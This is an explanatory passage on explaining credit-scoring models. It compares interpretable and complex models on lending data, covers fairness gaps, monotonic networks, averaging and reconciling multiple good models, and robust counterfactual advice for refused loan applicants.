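Comparisons on credit data have produced conflicting results. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used data that FICO released for a competition to explain black-box models. The competition's organisers believed that no accurate interpretable model existed. The table gives AUCs from these two studies and two others.

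| Data | Logistic regression | Additive model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern European lender (Alcarva) | 0.734 | – | 0.792 (neural network) |
| Taiwan credit cards (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.719 | – | 0.775 (boosted trees) |
| FICO (Rudin and colleagues) | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.792 (neural network) |
| LendingClub (Schwartz and colleagues) | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 (boosted trees) |

In Alcarva's data, the network's AUC was 0.058 higher than logistic regression's, an improvement many lenders would pay for. But the network also widened the gap in favourable decisions between groups. A disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group received them at 67% of the comparison group's rate under logistic regression and 58% under the network.

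The gap disappears on the FICO and LendingClub data. The differences on the FICO data are smaller than the variation between test samples, and an additive model with only 11 inputs still reached 0.790. FICO's inputs are already summaries of credit files, including an outside risk estimate, so a network may have had few patterns left to find. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their LendingClub models extensively, and better-tuned boosted trees might have done better.

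Alcarva did not test a flexible additive model, so part of that gap may come from fitting only straight lines. The more accurate FinRegLab models also had far more inputs, which may explain part of their advantage. A lender therefore needs to train a good interpretable model on its own data before concluding that it needs a network. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the European Banking Authority recommends that banks avoid overly complex models when simpler ones give similar results.

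As a compromise, Kanziga and colleagues kept a logistic scorecard, trained boosted trees to predict its errors, and added a weighted correction to its output. On the Taiwan data, this hybrid had an AUC of 0.776, slightly above that of the boosted trees alone. They call a prediction fully interpretable if the scorecard's output makes up at least 90% of the combined size of that output and the correction, but only 6.3% of test cases met that standard.

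The measure also depends on how risky the applicant is. If the trees' correction adds 5 percentage points to each prediction, an applicant the scorecard puts at 50% counts as fully interpretable (50 out of 55), but one it puts at 5% does not (5 out of 10).

A hybrid can also give some groups worse explanations than others. When a hybrid used East African survey data to predict who had a bank account, its predictions were 32 percentage points more likely to rely heavily on the trees for people with at most primary education than for better-educated people. The gap between rural and urban people was 18 points. These figures may not carry over to predicting loan default, but a lender with a hybrid model could run the same check.

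### Several good interpretable models

An interpretable model needs no surrogate, and anyone who can see the whole model can work out what it would do with any application. Anyone who saw the formulas of models A, B and C in the two-flag example could easily tell them apart. But the applicant usually receives only a short list of reasons, which can still fit many scorecards. The lender must also choose a group to compare the applicant with, and the two groups in the CFPB's examples led to different reasons for the same refusal by the same scorecard.

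Choosing an interpretable model also doesn't settle which of several equally good models to use. Rudin and colleagues explain why accurate simple models often exist. Suppose every complex model has a simple one close to it. If the good complex models are spread widely enough, several different simple models must lie among them and be about as accurate. So where an accurate interpretable model is likely to exist, there are likely to be several, and they may give different reasons.

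In the FICO data, the logistic regression relied heavily on the share of revolving credit in use. Shuffling that input made no difference to the additive model with an AUC of 0.806, which relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. These results are averages over many people, but they suggest that a refused applicant could be given card use as the reason under one interpretable model and inquiries under another, and each reason could be faithful to its model.

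Rudin and colleagues see this variety mainly as an opportunity. Programs can now find all the good models of certain simple kinds, such as small decision trees, usually within minutes. A lender could search the results for one that treats groups more equally or never rewards a worse credit record. This takes much more computing time than finding a single model, and other good models would still exist, but the lender could write down a reason for its choice.

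### Networks that cannot reward a worse record

Rudin counts models as lightly interpretable if they have rules about which direction an input can move the score. For instance, a lender can require that a larger past-due amount never improves the score. The credit bureau Equifax sells a network of this kind, called NeuroDecision. Its researchers McBurnett, Turner and colleagues describe the network in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, and they have a commercial interest in showing that the constraint works.

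In a network, an input affects the output along many paths, some of which can raise the score while others lower it. Equifax first uses past data to decide whether an increase in each input should raise or lower the score. It then constrains the network so that the combined effect of all the paths has that direction for every consumer, over the input's whole range. In one comparison, an unconstrained network trained on the same car-loan data as a constrained one gave consumers higher scores when they had more money past due.

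McBurnett and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression as a surrogate for a constrained network. Among consumers whom the network scored at 400, the surrogate's scores ranged from 348 to 563. Its reasons differed from the network's for 95% of consumers, sometimes only in their order and sometimes in all four reasons. These differences support taking reasons directly from the model that makes the decision, whether or not that model has constraints.

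In a constrained network, none of the changes that a Shapley value averages can go against the required direction. With a single reference profile, two constrained networks therefore can't give the same input attributions with opposite signs. Brunet and colleagues often found this contradiction among unconstrained models. With many reference applicants, some better than the applicant on that input and some worse, the average can still differ in sign between the two networks.

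However, models A, B and C in the two-flag example all satisfy the constraint, because adding a flag never lowers the risk score in any of them. They still have the same explanation, but their predictions differ for the applicant who pays down the cards. The constraint guarantees only that consumers who act on the reasons will not worsen their scores, provided nothing else changes, whereas McBurnett and colleagues conclude that these consumers will always improve their scores. Networks A and C also satisfy the constraint, yet they give different main reasons.

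An independent study, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), compares boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets. The constraints lowered AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9%. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets and greatest on small ones with many constrained inputs. The study did not test neural networks. McBurnett and colleagues report that their constrained networks outperformed unconstrained ones on later data in every test they ran. That is plausible if the unconstrained networks had fitted noise, but McBurnett and colleagues chose both the tests and the models used for comparison.

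### Averaging and reconciling models

A lender could train many networks and average their outputs. For a fixed reference profile and output scale, the Shapley values of the average model are the average of the separate models' Shapley values. The next table shows the results of averaging networks A and C.

| | Network A | Network C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 18% | 18% | 18% |
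| Same applicant with debt payments at 20% of income | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| Same applicant with no late payments | 8% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Points due to debt payments | 7.5 | 2 | 4.75 |
| Points due to late payments | 6.5 | 12 | 9.25 |

Averaging attributions over more networks makes the reasons steadier. If an attribution has a standard deviation of 3 points across random seeds, its average over 25 independently trained networks has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But the lender must run all 25 networks for each application, and a different training method could still change the average.

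The explanation is faithful only if the lender also makes its decisions with the average. Suppose it decides with network A but reports the average attributions because they are more stable. The notice will then list late payments first, although network A gave more weight to debts, and the applicant will not learn that reducing the debts would be enough for approval.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, go further than averaging by editing the models' predictions until they agree. Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, repeatedly picks the two models that disagree most on data held out of training. It finds the cases where one model's prediction is higher by more than a set margin, and checks which model was worse at predicting what happened. It then shifts the worse model's predictions by

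$$z=\lambda(\bar y-\bar f)+(1-\lambda)(\bar c-\bar f)$$

where $\bar y$ is the actual rate of the outcome in those cases, $\bar f$ is the worse model's average prediction, $\bar c$ is the average prediction of all the models at the start, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and agreement.

Suppose network C predicts that 15% of borrowers with two late payments and ordinary debts will default, network A predicts 7%, and 8% actually default. C is the worse model. Its prediction is 7 points above the actual rate and 4 points above the initial average of 11%. With $\lambda=0.5$, the method shifts C's prediction by $0.5\times(-7)+0.5\times(-4)=-5.5$ points, to 9.5%. The method keeps a change only if it makes the predictions more accurate.

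Haghighat and colleagues applied reconciliation to the 25 best models on each of four datasets, on income, reoffending, moving house and travel time. They counted how often two models' predictions differed by more than 5 percentage points. Reconciliation reduced that rate by between 91% and 99.8%, while accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with simple averaging.

None of the datasets concerned credit, and the researchers measured agreement between predictions, not reasons. Networks A and C already agree about the refused applicant and differ only on applications that the bank rarely receives. The method skips disagreements that appear in too few held-out cases, so it may leave those differences in place.

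Haghighat and colleagues also tested a preparatory step that changes a recorded outcome when the models confidently predict the opposite. This would be risky in lending because some low-risk borrowers do default. If the models give 1,000 borrowers a 2% default probability and 20 of them default, the models are right about the risk. Relabelling those 20 as good payers would make the group look completely safe in the data used to train later models.

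Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. A bank that used this model to make its decisions could read the reasons directly from it, but if the bank kept using the reconciled predictions, the model would be just another surrogate.

### Reporting only what good models agree on

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes reporting only statements about attributions that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. The method first keeps the inputs whose attributions have the same sign in all the models. It then ranks two of these inputs against each other only if their order is the same in every model.

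For networks A, B and C, the agreed statement would be that debts and late payments both raised the applicant's estimated risk, with neither ranked first. This is less specific than any one network's explanation, but it is true of all three. If the lender's own model is in the set, an agreed statement is always true of it, while an average may not be.

A single model that contradicts a statement is enough to remove it. If each of 36 models independently had a 2% chance of contradicting a statement, it would have about an even chance of being removed. Adding models can only shorten the list, so a lender that searches more thoroughly will have less to say. This gives lenders an incentive to search less, since a small set of similar models will agree on more statements.

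The omissions are a particular problem for adverse action notices. Suppose the lender used the FICO logistic regression and refused someone mainly because of card use. The agreed list could omit card use because the additive model gives it little or no weight, but US rules would still require the lender to report it. An agreed list is better suited to other purposes, for example showing which warning signs the lender's data support regardless of the model.

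### Advice that works for every good model

An applicant may care less about the reasons than about getting approved next time. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) searches for the smallest change to an application that would lead to approval under every model in an approximate Rashomon set. For networks A, B and C and a 10% limit, reducing the debts alone works only under A, and having no late payments alone works only under A and C. Making both changes works under all three.

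ElliCE finds such changes without testing the models one by one. It starts with a linear model whose coefficients $\hat\theta$ fit the data best, and approximates the set of nearly equivalent models by an ellipsoid around those coefficients. A matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises as the coefficients move away from the best ones. If a higher score is better and $t$ is the score needed for approval, a changed application $x_c$ works for every model in the ellipsoid exactly when

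$$\hat\theta^{\top}x_c-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x_c^{\top}H^{-1}x_c}\;\ge\;t$$

The first term is the best-fitting model's score. The square root is the most that score could drop under any other model in the set, and it grows with the tolerance $\epsilon$.

Suppose a model uses card balances and total debts, each with a coefficient of 1 and measured in standard deviations better than average. The applicant is average on both and scores 0, and approval requires a score of 1. Take $\epsilon=0.01$ and

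$$H=0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which reflects a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs.

| Change | Score from the best-fitting model | Largest deduction | Lowest score in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve card balances by 2 | 2 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| Improve both inputs by 1 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.68 |

Both changes would work under the bank's current model, but the first would fail under some equally good models. The data determine the inputs' combined effect fairly well but not how much each one matters separately, so advice about only one of them is unreliable.

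For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer and leave the earlier layers fixed. The formula's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a network the bank has retrained from scratch, so they tested such networks directly. They also tested networks made by adding random noise to the weights, and networks made by deliberately changing the weights as far as the loss limit allowed. The table gives results for neural networks on the FICO data, with distances in standardised units. Delta Robustness and T:Rex are rival methods for finding robust advice.

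| | ElliCE | Delta Robustness | T:Rex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that worked for every retrained network | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Advice that worked for every network with random noise | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Advice that worked for every deliberately altered network | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Size of change, retrained networks | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Size of change, deliberately altered networks | 5.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
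| Computing time | 1.8 seconds | 242 seconds | 7 seconds |

On German Credit, all three methods succeeded at least 97% of the time, so ElliCE's advantage there was mainly speed. The FICO results show that advice can remain valid after retraining, but that protecting it against a wider range of models requires larger changes. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the required change always grows with the tolerance. They compared ElliCE only with other methods designed for robustness, so the table doesn't show how much more applicants would have to change than with ordinary counterfactuals.

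Robust advice can still be useless. In one German Credit example, a 44-year-old applicant wanted to borrow 10,127 marks over 48 months to buy a car. ElliCE's first suggestion was to borrow 7,584 marks over 37 months and be 54 years old. When Turbal and colleagues fixed age and other features the applicant could not change, the suggestion became 7,073 marks over about 35 months, along with a registered telephone. That is 30% less than the applicant wanted to borrow and might not pay for the car. The lender also has to decide which features are fixed and how to measure the size of a change, and different choices could produce different advice for the same applicant.

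This kind of advice also can't replace the reasons in a notice. A refused applicant might need to fix both debts and late payments to be safe under every model, even though the bank's own network would have approved the loan after either change. The bank would have to list the reasons its network refused the loan separately from the steps that should still work after retraining. Turbal and colleagues trained the later models on a different half of the same data and found that ElliCE did at least as well as its rivals. They did not test a change in the economy or in the bank's approval limit, either of which could make the advice fail.
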